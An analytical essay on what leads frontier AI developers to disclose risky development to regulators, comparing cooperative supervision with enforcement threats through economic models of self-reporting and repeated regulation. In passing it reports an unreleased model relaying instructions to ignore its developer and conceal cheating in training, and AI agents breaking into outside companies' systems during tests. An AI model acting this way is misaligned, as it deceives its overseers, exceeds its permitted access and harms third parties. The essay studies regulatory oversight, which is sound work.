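# Cooperative supervision or enforcement threat: what makes AI companies disclose risky development to regulators

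## The disclosure problem and the two approaches to it

Disclosure to a regulator means giving a public authority information that it did not have, whether or not the public learns of it. Banks, airlines and drug makers have had to do this for decades, but the duty is new for AI companies. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. The AI Office began enforcing the law only on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

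The companies concerned are frontier developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They train the most capable general-purpose models. They learn of a model's dangers before any government does, but telling a government can lose them money, take up their time and limit what they can do. People who study regulation disagree about what makes companies disclose these dangers anyway. Some think an open, continuing relationship with a supervisor can lead companies to disclose, while others think only the prospect of investigation and penalty will work.

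### What a developer knows first

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a developer could tell a government. Much of the list consists of results from developers' tests of their models for dangerous abilities. These tests check whether a model can find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them, copy itself, or instruct a user in obtaining or making a dangerous pathogen. The list also includes safeguards that failed, training runs still in preparation, and near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not.

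Much risky development leaves no trace outside the company. In September 2026, OpenAI published six cases of misbehaviour by its models. In one, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI's own instructions and conceal cheating during training. Such an episode has no outside victim to complain. Companies also use models internally before the public hears of them. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues that officials with access to a company could learn of capability gains it has not yet announced and watch how it uses its own AI tools.

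Governments have faced such a gap before. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the oil company ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. The AI case is harder in one respect, because universities cannot test an unreleased AI model unless the developer gives them access. University scientists could build their own climate models, and their projections agreed with ExxonMobil's, so a government could have asked them.

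### Three ways for information to reach a regulator

A company may disclose a matter to a regulator because the law requires it, because it chooses to, or because the regulator demands it. Required and voluntary reports both count as self-reports if the regulator has not yet discovered the matter. When a regulator demands disclosure, it already knows or suspects something.

A single case can involve more than one of these routes. Officials confirmed in CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* that OpenAI and Anthropic each told the Commission in July 2026, before the public knew, that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. The Commission later judged the voluntary answers insufficient and demanded more information, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which relies on reporting by Euronews.

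A legal duty to report does not make voluntary disclosure unnecessary, because the company is the first to judge whether the duty applies. Reporting duties have been common in AI policy at least since *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) named them as one of three building blocks for regulating frontier models.

Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Draft Guidance Issued On Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) sets out the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. These are all harms that have already happened, so the duty to report serious incidents doesn't cover near misses or a test showing that a model can help design a pathogen. Near-miss data belong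 in a report on a general-purpose model only where the developer can reasonably connect them to a serious incident, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal.

The definition also leaves room for argument after something goes wrong outside the company. OpenAI notified the AI Office when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but it filed no incident report on its agents' activity at RubyGems, a public software registry, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent security researchers made the RubyGems episode public and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. The seriousness of the incident therefore depended in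 part on what OpenAI's own investigation found. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading its duty narrowly, and adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers tests before release, because it exempts most research and testing done before a product enters the market. A Commission official thinks the Act can apply once a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

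A clearer definition would help, but only up to a point. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, since a company that never runs a test has no results to report.

Voluntary schemes still leave the judgement to the company. Under the programme announced in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, researchers pass cases to the company's senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. A regulator's demand for information takes the first judgement away from the company, but the regulator has to know enough to make that demand.

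### What telling costs, and what silence costs

If a company reports an event that broke a rule, it gives the regulator evidence for a penalty, and injured parties may use the same facts in court. Kolt and colleagues list legal liability as one of four worries that discourage developers from disclosing. The other three are losing trade secrets, damaging their reputation, and competitors avoiding the same risks by keeping quiet.

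Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than major fines in the first year of enforcement. He said an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could do more damage than a one-time penalty. This is only a vendor's forecast, but the reasoning fits a developer racing its rivals to release a model, because delay may hurt it more than a fine.

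Leaks are another risk. Wills warns that access to company information could make supervisors a target for hackers. If hackers stole a file explaining how a model helps to build a weapon, people outside the company would be in danger too.

Disclosure can also bring further scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission, and both now face an AI Office investigation, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Hardwareluxx describes the Commission's action so far as a request for information, with no finding of a violation. In the United States, California's attorney general and a coalition of Republican state attorneys general are examining the Hugging Face case, as 24 Chasa's *OpenAI разкри нова атака на своя ИИ* reports. It would be wrong to blame these inquiries on disclosure, since the victims of the break-ins could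 have reported them themselves, but another developer's lawyers may still conclude that disclosing little is safer.

A company that stays silent faces a penalty only if someone finds out, so the relevant quantity is the expected sanction, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability of discovery. On paper the penalty under the AI Act is large, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For high-risk systems, a separate class under the Act, Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) lists distribution restrictions, product withdrawals, publicity and civil claims as further possible consequences of failing to report.

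The probability of detection is harder to estimate. The AI Office runs an anonymous channel for engineers, contractors and compliance staff, and companies that build products on someone else's model can file complaints about its maker. Security researchers and victims supply the rest of the AI Office's information. Many outsiders may notice a break-in, but a worrying test result on an unreleased model will probably come out only if an employee speaks, so the same fine is a much weaker reason to disclose the test result.

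A company that stays silent and is found out also loses credibility. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had made them public, and CNA reports a debate over whether their full extent is known yet. A regulator who learns of incidents this way has reason to doubt the company's earlier reports too, including the honest ones.

### The supervisor and the investigator

The transparent relationship is modelled on bank supervision. According to Wills, bank supervisors read internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at all levels, examine new products before they reach the market and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. They do this without waiting for a suspected offence. In the pure form of this approach, the company shares problems early and the regulator says in advance how it will treat what the company discloses. In *Dedicated continuous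 supervision of AI companies*, Bennett finds finance a more instructive comparison than nuclear power, even though a reactor accident more obviously resembles an AI catastrophe. Bennett argues that high-stakes, fast-moving industries need officials who watch individual companies continuously, because periodic inspections and standard reports are not enough on their own.

The argument for cooperative supervision is that a threat of punishment gets companies to disclose only what a rule already covers, and nobody can write rules for dangers that nobody has noticed. An official in regular contact with a company's engineers may hear about a near miss that no statute mentions and can respond with advice, whereas a prosecutor could only charge or decline to charge. Companies also have a reason to keep sharing information, because doing so can earn them lighter oversight. Wills concedes that officials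 may become too deferential to an industry that pays far better than government does, and that wide discretion invites arbitrary decisions. Another danger is that a supervisor who depends on a company's goodwill for information may hesitate to act on it.

The enforcement approach models the regulator on an investigator, who has no standing relationship with the company. An investigation begins with a complaint, a leak or a news story, proceeds through legally binding demands, and may end in a penalty or a prosecution. A company facing this kind of regulator discloses when it expects hiding to have worse consequences than disclosing.

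Defenders of the enforcement threat start from conflict of interest. ExxonMobil knew about climate change but had no reason to share what it knew. They argue that a company in that position will tell a friendly supervisor whatever suits it, unless it expects to lose more from silence than it gains. The threat also affects firms that do not want to cooperate, which are probably the ones the regulator most needs to hear from. Its weakness is that it depends on the regulator detecting what companies conceal. It may also lead a prudent company to write fewer internal memos, since any of them could become evidence, and to send lawyers to meetings that engineers would otherwise attend.

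Each approach includes elements of the other. Wills's supervisor could delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence, and the arrangement would depend on a law barring companies that refuse supervision from certain activities, such as very large training runs. Kolt and colleagues recommend both safe harbours, which are legal promises that a company meeting stated conditions will not face liability, and sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. In July 2026 the Commission spoke of good collaboration with OpenAI (Swissinfo, *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*), but by October its AI Office was reportedly investigating the company. In practice, regulators differ in how much they rely on each approach and when they move from conversation to compulsion.

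### Why privacy regulators are the nearest precedent

No country has supervised frontier AI for long enough to show which mix of cooperation and enforcement threat works. The closest available evidence is the record of data protection authorities, the public bodies that enforce privacy law. They oversee many of the same companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, and did so long before the current generation of AI models.

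The legal rules are similar too. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires a company to notify the authority within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The company judges that risk itself, much as it decides whether an AI incident is serious. Before starting a high-risk use of personal data, it must write an impact assessment, and if it cannot reduce the risk, it must consult the authority. Fines for the most serious violations reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act sets fines for general-purpose models in the same way, but with lower figures. The law firm Latham & Watkins already advises companies to align their AI incident reporting with their GDPR duties.

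Each EU member state has at least one authority of its own, and their styles differ. Some prefer guidance and long exchanges with companies, while others turn to orders and fines sooner. This variation is closer to an experiment on regulatory style than anything in AI policy, although the countries also differ in many other ways.

The comparison with data breaches is weaker in other ways. It is usually fairly clear whether someone gained access to records, but competent people may disagree about whether test results show a dangerous capability. Outsiders also tend to expose breaches, when stolen records appear for sale or customers notice fraud. Breaches are common enough for an authority to compare one company's reporting with another's. There are few frontier developers, and the worst events that regulators fear from them have not happened, so regulators have no base rate for judging whether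 a company's silence is suspicious. Officials also need scarcer expertise to assess a capability report than a breach notice, and the information in a capability report is more dangerous to hold.

Bommasani and colleagues note that California's legislature has amended the state's breach notification law several times to cover more kinds of information, in response to evidence of new threats. Legislators could widen a narrow AI reporting duty in the same way, but developers hold much of the evidence legislators would need. Experience with privacy law is therefore a better guide to how companies report incidents than to how they would report a dangerous capability that no outsider has seen.

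## Models of a single decision to report

Economists who model self-reporting usually start with one company, one violation and one choice. Only the company knows about the violation, and it reports if that costs less than staying silent. These models leave out conscience and any later dealings with the regulator, so they describe real companies poorly, but they are useful for working out what a penalty, or a discount on one, can achieve by itself.

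### The reporting condition

Suppose the regulator will discover a violation with probability p and then impose a penalty S. The expected sanction for staying silent is p × S. A company that reports pays a sanction r, which may be lower than S, and also bears the cost k of the scrutiny that follows, such as lawyers' fees, staff time and delayed products. If the company cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, it reports when

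r + k < p × S, or equivalently r < p × S − k.

A company might face a penalty of $50 million and a scrutiny cost of $4 million. If the probability of discovery is 0.2, the expected sanction for not reporting is $10 million, so the company reports only if the sanction after reporting is below $6 million. If the probability is 0.5, the expected sanction rises to $25 million and the limit to $21 million.

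| Probability of discovery | Expected sanction | Sanction after reporting must be below | Discount on the $50 million penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $2.5 million | −$1.5 million | 103% |
| 0.08 | $4 million | $0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | $10 million | $6 million | 88% |
| 0.5 | $25 million | $21 million | 58% |
| 0.9 | $45 million | $41 million | 18% |

If the probability of discovery is 0.08, even complete forgiveness leaves the company no better off reporting than staying silent. Below that, the regulator would have to pay the company to come forward. If there is no chance of discovery, the expected sanction for silence is zero, however large the penalty.

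A regulator that rarely discovers anything could raise the penalty instead. To keep the limit at $6 million, it would need a penalty of $200 million if the probability of discovery were 0.05, and $1 billion if it were 0.01. Part of the penalty can be a separate charge for concealment. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, give the example of American law on hazardous substances, under which a company that fails to report a release may face fines or imprisonment on top of any penalty for the release.

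Officials also have to understand the evidence they find. Kaplow and Shavell consider examiners who sometimes clear a guilty party by mistake. If officials who have the right file would miss the problem half the time, the expected sanction in the example falls from $10 million to $5 million, and the company reports only if the sanction for reporting is below $1 million. This matters for AI because test results can be hard to interpret.

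The discount should also shrink as evidence accumulates. Kaplow and Shavell argue that someone who confesses when the police know little should get a large reduction, and someone who confesses late a small one. If a journalist's questions raise the discovery probability from 0.2 to 0.5, a regulator that still offers the $6 million sanction is reducing it by up to $15 million more than necessary.

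### How large the discount should be

Kaplow and Shavell show that an authority can offer a discount for reporting without weakening deterrence. They begin with an authority that examines people at random and penalises the violators it finds. They then let violators report themselves, pay a fixed sanction and avoid examination. If the authority sets that sanction equal to the expected sanction for violators who do not report, or just below it, a would-be violator expects practically the same penalty as before and makes the same choice about whether to break the rule.

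The authority saves money because it no longer examines companies that report. Suppose 30 of 100 companies break a rule, and the authority examines a fifth of all companies at $1 million each. Without self-reporting, it spends $20 million on 20 examinations. If all 30 violators report, it examines a fifth of the remaining 70 and spends $14 million. It has to keep examining companies that don't report, because the violators reported only to avoid the risk of being caught. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, since they face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one.

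In Kaplow and Shavell's model, violators who report themselves bear no scrutiny cost, because a report ends the authority's interest in them. For an AI developer, a report may be what starts the inquiry. The regulator then has to set the sanction so that the sanction and the scrutiny cost total just under $10 million. Suppose a violation is worth $8 million to a company. The company obeys the rule if the total is nearly $10 million, but if the sanction is only $2 million and scrutiny costs $4 million, it can break the rule, report itself and keep $2 million. Guerrero and Innes found signs of this in American state data from 1989 to 2003, where limited protection for companies that audited themselves tended to reduce toxic pollution but sweeping immunity increased it.

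A transparent relationship matters in this model because a regulator that keeps its follow-up questions proportionate lowers the scrutiny cost. If that cost falls from $4 million to $1 million, the regulator can charge reporters up to $9 million instead of $6 million and they will still come forward. The deterrent is as strong as before, and companies spend less on lawyers. But good relations don't raise the cost of silence in this model, so they cannot replace the chance of discovery.

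A company might also confess to a small problem to draw attention away from a large one. Kaplow and Shavell address this in a version of their model where violations differ in how much harm they do. The best policy in that version is to examine most often the companies that report nothing, less often those that admit minor violations, and never those that admit the worst violations. For AI, this would mean that regulators should still ask about a developer's other models after it reports a minor incident.

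Self-reporting is not guaranteed to save money either, because the authority must pay to process a report of every violation, including those it would never have found. In the example above, each report saves a fifth of a $1 million examination, and Kaplow and Shavell's formula implies that the scheme loses money if handling a case costs more than $250,000. They add that self-reporting may save nothing where officials must be present anyway, as with police posted at a roadside. The same would largely apply to the officials Bennett proposes to assign permanently to each AI company. Self-reporting would then have to be justified by the information it produces.

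Reports may also allow earlier repair. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) adds clean-up to the model and notes that companies that do not report clean up only when the authority catches them. Suppose a leak will cause $30 million of further harm unless the company spends $5 million on repairs. If the probability of discovery is 0.2, four out of five silent companies never make the repair. If reporting leads every company to make it, society gains an average of $20 million per leak, which may be far more than the authority saves on examinations.

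AI developers differ somewhat from Innes's polluters, because a company whose agents escape its controls has reasons to fix the controls whether or not it tells anyone. Disclosure may help outsiders more than the company, because a regulator that hears of a flaw early can warn other developers with similar systems, or the owners of software that a model has learned to attack. Early notice helps much less when the damage cannot be undone, such as after thieves have copied a model.

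### When the company has to look first

The analysis so far assumes that the company knows about its violation. But a developer often has to run tests to find out what its model can do, and testing creates records that someone else may find. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) give the example of the brewer Coors, which discovered during a costly review of its Colorado brewery that spilt beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the results, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations that officials would never have found themselves.

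Pfaff and Sanchirico model a company that does not know how much harm it is causing. It can pay to investigate and then decide whether to repair what it finds. Investigating makes the regulator more likely to learn of the harm, because it creates documents and gives employees something to report. In one of their examples, the regulator catches 30 per cent of companies that have investigated and 15 per cent of those that have not.

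Those two probabilities can be applied to a simple AI example. A developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its model has a flaw that would cause $30 million of harm to other people. A test costs $2 million and a repair costs $20 million. The fine for an unrepaired flaw is $100 million, so the expected fine for a company that has tested is $30 million, equal to the harm.

- For society, testing costs $2 million plus half of the $20 million repair, or $12 million on average. Not testing costs half of the $30 million harm, or $15 million. The developer should test.
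- For the developer, testing also costs $12 million on average, because it would rather repair a flaw for $20 million than face an expected fine of $30 million. If it does not test, it expects to pay half of 15 per cent of $100 million, which is $7.5 million. It does not test.

The fine is high enough to make a company repair a flaw it knows about, but too low to make it look for one. Doubling the fine for everyone would make the developer test, but a developer that found a flaw would then face an expected fine of $60 million and might spend nearly that much to prevent $30 million of harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic solution is to base the fine on whether the company investigated. In the example, a developer that had tested would pay $100 million for an unrepaired flaw, and one that had not would pay $200 million. Both would then expect to pay $30 million for each flaw, and testing would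 be cheaper.

Repairing some flaws costs more than the harm they do. Finding one of these does nothing for a company except double its chance of a fine, which gives it another reason not to look for flaws.

Companies have the same difficulty in monitoring their own staff, which is the subject of *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994). *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) explains the effect in general terms. If a company is liable for every violation by its employees, monitoring them reduces the number of violations but makes the authorities more likely to learn of those that remain. Suppose monitoring cuts violations from ten a year to eight but raises the chance of discovery from 10 to 20 per cent. With a fine of $10 million per discovered violation, the company's expected fines rise from $10 million to $16 million a year,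 even though its employees commit fewer violations.

### What a duty to test or keep logs changes

Pfaff and Sanchirico's two-level fine works only if the regulator knows who investigated, and they doubt that it usually will. A legal duty to test helps because a company that cannot produce its test records has broken the rule whether or not its model is flawed, and missing records are much easier to discover than a hidden flaw. If the regulator notices 90% of skipped tests, a fine of only $10 million adds $9 million to the expected cost of not testing. In the example, this raises that cost from $7.5 million to $16.5 million, well above the $12 million cost of testing.

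If developers must keep logs, meaning automatic records of what a model has done, those records exist whether or not anyone at the company reads them, so testing no longer makes discovery more likely. If logs raise the probability of discovery to 30 per cent for every developer, one that does not test expects to pay $15 million and would do better to test, even though the fine has not changed. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that in an earlier model by Shavell, where investigating did not affect the chance of a penalty, ordinary liability for harm was enough incentive to investigate.

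Arlen and Kraakman favour duties to monitor, investigate and report, partly because employees may not believe a company's promise to investigate itself. After a violation, an investigation costs money and may produce evidence against the company, so employees can reasonably expect management not to investigate. A large extra penalty for failing to investigate gives them less reason to expect this.

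Duties are less suited to prevention, because a company usually knows better than a court which safeguards suit its business. Arlen and Kraakman think liability for harm makes better use of that knowledge. They therefore recommend combining duties with liability, with a high penalty for companies that neglect their duties and a lower but still substantial one for companies that fulfil them. The lower penalty equals the harm divided by the probability of discovery. In the AI example, that is $30 million divided by 0.3, or $100 million.

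A duty to test can also produce bad tests. A developer could put little effort into a required test, or choose a version of the model that is likely to do poorly, and still be able to document that it ran the test. Kolt and colleagues' concern that disclosure rules discourage rigorous testing applies here too, unless officials can judge a test's quality as well as confirm that it took place.

Regulators can try to infer whether a company has looked for its own violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest lower fines when the regulator finds a violation through a company's own documents, since companies that investigate are more likely to have such documents. They assume that documents play a part in 70 per cent of discoveries at companies that have investigated and 20 per cent at those that have not. The article sets the fines at one-third of the harm with documents and eight times the harm without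 them, but its calculations work only if the lower fine is one and a third times the harm. With that correction, both kinds of company expect to pay fines equal to the harm they cause. A prosecutor would find the lower fine odd, because documents showing that a company knew of a danger normally make its position worse.

Another of Pfaff and Sanchirico's proposals depends on disclosure. In the AI example, a developer that reported a flaw would pay $30 million, while one that the regulator caught without a report would pay $200 million. A developer that had tested but did not report the flaw would expect to pay $60 million, so it would rather report. One that had not tested would expect to pay $30 million for each flaw, which is enough to make testing worthwhile. But the result depends on honest reports, and they warn that companies may disclose their milder problems to conceal the serious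 ones. They also point out that the regulator must remain able to investigate even if every violator reports.

### When silence counts as bad news

A regulator may be able to learn from a company's silence. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, people with private information will reveal it without the threat of a penalty. Economists call this result unravelling.

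In a simple example, five developers have each run the same danger test and scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 1 is the safest. The regulator knows that all five have results and can check any result it receives. It supervises each silent company according to the average danger of the silent group. If nobody reports, that average is 3, so the companies scoring 1 and 2 reveal their results to get lighter supervision. The average among the rest is now 4, so the company scoring 3 reveals its result too. That raises the average to 4.5, and the company scoring 4 does the same. Only the most dangerous company is still silent, so the regulator can infer its score.

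In this model, companies disclose because the regulator treats safer companies better and assumes the worst of those that stay silent, not because they fear a fine. The regulator must therefore be willing and legally able to act on an inference. It could reasonably inspect a silent company, but it could hardly fine one based only on the average risk among silent companies.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop partway if outsiders do not know whether someone has any information to reveal. If there are five more developers that have run no test, with an average danger of 3, the regulator cannot distinguish them from developers that are hiding a result. The companies scoring 1, 2 and 3 still come forward, but the average danger of the silent group then rises only to about 3.4. The companies scoring 4 and 5, which the regulator most needs to hear from, gain by staying silent because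 the regulator takes them for typical untested companies.

A duty to test would restore unravelling here if the regulator could confirm that each test had taken place, because it would then know that every silent company had a result. Even a register of completed tests, without scores, would help. Companies that can plead ignorance have one more reason not to test. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model too, a company that has not investigated has nothing to disclose.

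### Where AI developers differ from the companies in the models

Kaplow and Shavell assume that people know whether they have committed a violation. A developer often does not, because the law may not make clear whether an incident was serious enough to report. Suppose it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that an event was a violation. If it reports, it bears the $4 million scrutiny cost whether or not the event was a violation, but it risks a penalty for silence only if the event was one. The condition for reporting becomes r < p × S − k/q, where q is the chance of a violation. At a discovery probability of 0.2, the right-hand side is $10 million minus $10 million, or zero, so even complete forgiveness no longer gives the company a reason to report.

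If no rule covers a near miss or an alarming test result, the expected sanction is zero, so the regulator cannot offer leniency in return for a report. In these models a company would then report only if the law made it an offence not to, or if reporting brought some benefit, such as the lighter supervision in the unravelling example. Supporters of cooperative supervision rely heavily on such benefits, many of which depend on repeated dealings between the company and the regulator.

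The probability of discovery is also far less certain than the calculations suggest. Kaplow and Shavell recognise that some people stay silent because they underestimate it. A regulator that believes the probability is 0.2 might set the sanction for reporters at $5 million. If developers believe it is 0.1, they will report only if the sanction is below $1 million, so they will stay silent. There have been too few AI cases to show which estimate is right.

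The probability that the authorities learn of a problem depends partly on what the company does. If 40 employees know of the problem and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is about 33 per cent. If only ten know, it is under 10 per cent. Protection for employees who report can therefore give a company more reason to disclose, but it also gives management a reason to tell fewer people, including some who might have fixed the problem.

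Kaplow and Shavell also assume that the maximum penalty is at least as large as the harm. The worst harms that people fear from AI would exceed what any company owns, so no fine could match them. Fines may also be too small to change ordinary decisions. For example, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue might face a maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover, the level in the AI Act. The fine could reach $600 million, but if the probability of discovery is 0.2, the expected fine is $120 million. If reporting a problem would delay a product and cost the company 1 per cent of a year's revenue, or $200 million, the company would stay silent even if the regulator promised not to fine it for what it reported. To change that decision, the regulator would have to make discovery more likely, raise the penalty for concealment or reduce the delay that reporting causes.

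## Models of repeated dealings between company and regulator

A company that will never deal with the regulator again only has to weigh the drawbacks of reporting against the risk of being caught. But most companies deal with their regulator repeatedly, and officials remember how they behaved. A company can therefore benefit from being honest even when the penalty for a single matter is too small to make honesty worthwhile on its own. The regulator also loses by treating companies badly, because they will tell it less in future.

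### Scholz's enforcement game

In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz (1984) models the dealings between a company and a regulator as a repeated game. In each round, the company either complies in good faith or evades, and the regulator is either flexible or strict. A flexible regulator overlooks trivial violations and accepts cheaper ways of reaching the same goal, while a strict one enforces every rule as written. Neither side knows the other's choice until the round is over.

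The figures in the table are illustrative, but they draw on two air pollution cases in California. In one, a company and its regulator agreed on changes to production that cut emissions further than the legally required equipment would have, and at lower cost. In the other, legal battles delayed a company's modernisation for years, and the company finally installed the smallest device the law allowed.

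| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | Costs the company $2 million a year; cuts pollution by 100 tons | Costs $4 million; cuts 125 tons |
| Company evades | Costs $1 million; cuts 50 tons | Costs $3 million; cuts 75 tons |

If the two sides meet only once, the company saves $1 million by evading, whatever the regulator does, and the regulator cuts another 25 tons by being strict, whatever the company does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which they end up with evasion and strict enforcement although both would do better with compliance and flexibility.

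If the company and regulator keep meeting, the regulator can play tit for tat. It starts out flexible, turns strict after any round in which the company evaded, and becomes flexible again once the company complies. Whether this works depends on how much the company cares about the future. Scholz measures that with a discount parameter, which is the value today of a dollar next round, multiplied by the probability that there will be a next round. With the payoffs in the table, the company does best by complying if its parameter is above 0.5. Scholz puts the parameter of an average industrial corporation at about 0.8. At that level, complying every year costs $10 million in today's money and evading every year costs $13 million. At 0.4, complying costs $3.3 million and evading costs $3 million.

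The game is about pollution, but Scholz applies its logic to disclosure too. He expects companies to share newly discovered problems that no rule covers if the agency is likely to help solve them, and to share less if they think the agency will write a simple rule and enforce it rigidly. The prospect of help gives a company a reason to report a near miss that broke no rule, and such a reason is hard to derive from models of a single decision.

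Cooperation depends heavily on how much better the regulator treats cooperative companies than uncooperative ones. In another of Scholz's examples, cooperation requires a discount parameter above 0.67. If the regulator lets cooperative companies use methods that cost 10 per cent less, the requirement falls to 0.23. Lower sanctions for cooperative companies have a similar effect, which depends on the size of the reduction rather than the size of the basic sanction. But if the regulator asks cooperative companies to spend about 1.6 per cent more, the requirement rises to 0.92. A regulator that responds to openness with many new demands may therefore soon make companies less open.

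### When the next release is worth more than the relationship

Suppose an AI developer releases one model a year and faces Scholz's costs multiplied by ten. With a flexible regulator, it pays $20 million a year if it is open about its problems and $10 million if it hides them. With a strict regulator, it pays $40 million if it is open and $30 million if it is not. Its discount parameter is 0.8.

Hiding a bad test result in an ordinary year saves the developer $10 million, but it must then spend a year being open with a strict regulator to win back flexible treatment. That year costs an extra $20 million, or $16 million in present value, so the developer discloses the result.

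Now suppose that a rival is about to launch, and that disclosure would delay the developer's own release and cost it $100 million in sales. Hiding the result saves $110 million. Even if the regulator stayed strict for ever, the developer would pay only $10 million more a year, a loss worth $40 million today, so it hides the result. To make disclosure worthwhile, the regulator would have to keep the cost of the delay below $30 million, or make strict treatment cost at least $27.5 million a year more than flexible treatment. Reviewing reports quickly might be easier than finding harsher penalties.

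Cooperation can also fail because the company doubts that the relationship will last. If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new government will abolish the regulator before next year, its discount parameter falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which is too low for cooperation even in an ordinary year. Scholz adds that companies close to bankruptcy care little about future treatment. The same may be true of a developer that expects whoever wins the AI race to take the whole market.

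The regulator must also find out what the company did. Scholz treats uncertainty about this as a longer wait between rounds. If the regulator needs two years to learn of an evasion, the parameter falls from 0.8 to 0.64. By the same arithmetic, cooperation barely holds with a three-year wait and fails with a four-year wait. If the regulator never finds out, the company does best by cheating, as it did when it had only one decision to make.

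An AI regulator would have the advantage of overseeing only a handful of frontier developers. Scholz cites a count of 1,515 sites per inspector at the American workplace safety agency, which relied heavily on deterrence. The food processing and storage division of the Food and Drug Administration, which had a more cooperative reputation, had 77.

### Persuasion with penalties behind it

In Scholz's game, the regulator can only be flexible or strict. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite built on this game in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), proposing a pyramid of responses. At the wide base, where most cases should end, officials try to persuade the company. If it does not respond, they send a warning, then seek civil penalties and then criminal ones. At the top, they suspend or revoke its licence. When the company improves, officials move back down the pyramid.

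Ayres and Braithwaite claim that persuasion works best when the regulator can impose severe penalties, because a company listens to advice more carefully if it knows what could happen if it doesn't. The regulator needs milder penalties too, because if all it can do is close a company down, it cannot credibly threaten to do so over a late report. They also advise against starting with punishment, since it wastes the goodwill of managers who would have complied out of duty or concern for their reputation.

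Scholz reports an estimate that fits this picture. Chester Bowles, who had worked at the American price control office during the Second World War, thought that about 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would always break it. The other 75 per cent would probably comply, but only if the threat to punish the 5 per cent was convincing. These figures are an official's impression, and nobody knows how frontier developers would divide among the three groups.

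Many regulators cannot or will not use the upper steps of the pyramid. Some cannot revoke a licence because their industry does not require one, and others have powers that they are afraid to use. Bova (2024) points out in *Both eyes open* that it is very hard to bar a company from a market where it is well established. The paper's example is Microsoft, which faced legal action over anti-competitive behaviour and still operates in the same markets. If hospitals and government offices rely on a developer's models, a regulator's threat to have them withdrawn may be no more believable than a threat to close a company over a late report.

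Officials may also misread a company's motives, which matters because the pyramid depends on telling reluctance from honest difficulty. Serious violations are hard to find, so inspectors often judge by the attitude of managers and the general state of the premises. Scholz mentions interviews in which many workplace safety inspectors recalled at least one company that had used their trust to evade the rules. Officials could instead wrongly suspect an honest company. An AI developer that tests thoroughly will have more problems to report than one that hardly tests, so officials who treat the number of reports as a sign of bad conduct will escalate against the wrong company.

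Escalation also takes time. Officials can write to a factory twice about a leaking pipe before fining it, but an AI developer may release a model, or lose control of a copy, before officials reach the second step. For the gravest dangers, officials would have to start with stronger measures, which would give companies less reason to disclose risks early.

### Whether the regulator will keep its word

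A regulator that has promised flexible treatment may be tempted to break the promise once it has the information. In Scholz's table, the regulator cuts another 25 tons by turning strict on a company that complied. Disclosure increases the temptation because the company has handed over the evidence. The cooperative company in California took this kind of risk when it developed new methods without formal approval. It sent the agency formal letters about its progress, but officials would discuss them only unofficially by phone.

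Politicians and the public may also force the regulator to be tougher. Scholz observes that after a well-publicised disaster, agencies are likely to crack down on all companies, including those that have cooperated. In 2008 the American aviation regulator proposed fining Southwest Airlines over missed inspections that the airline had itself disclosed the year before.

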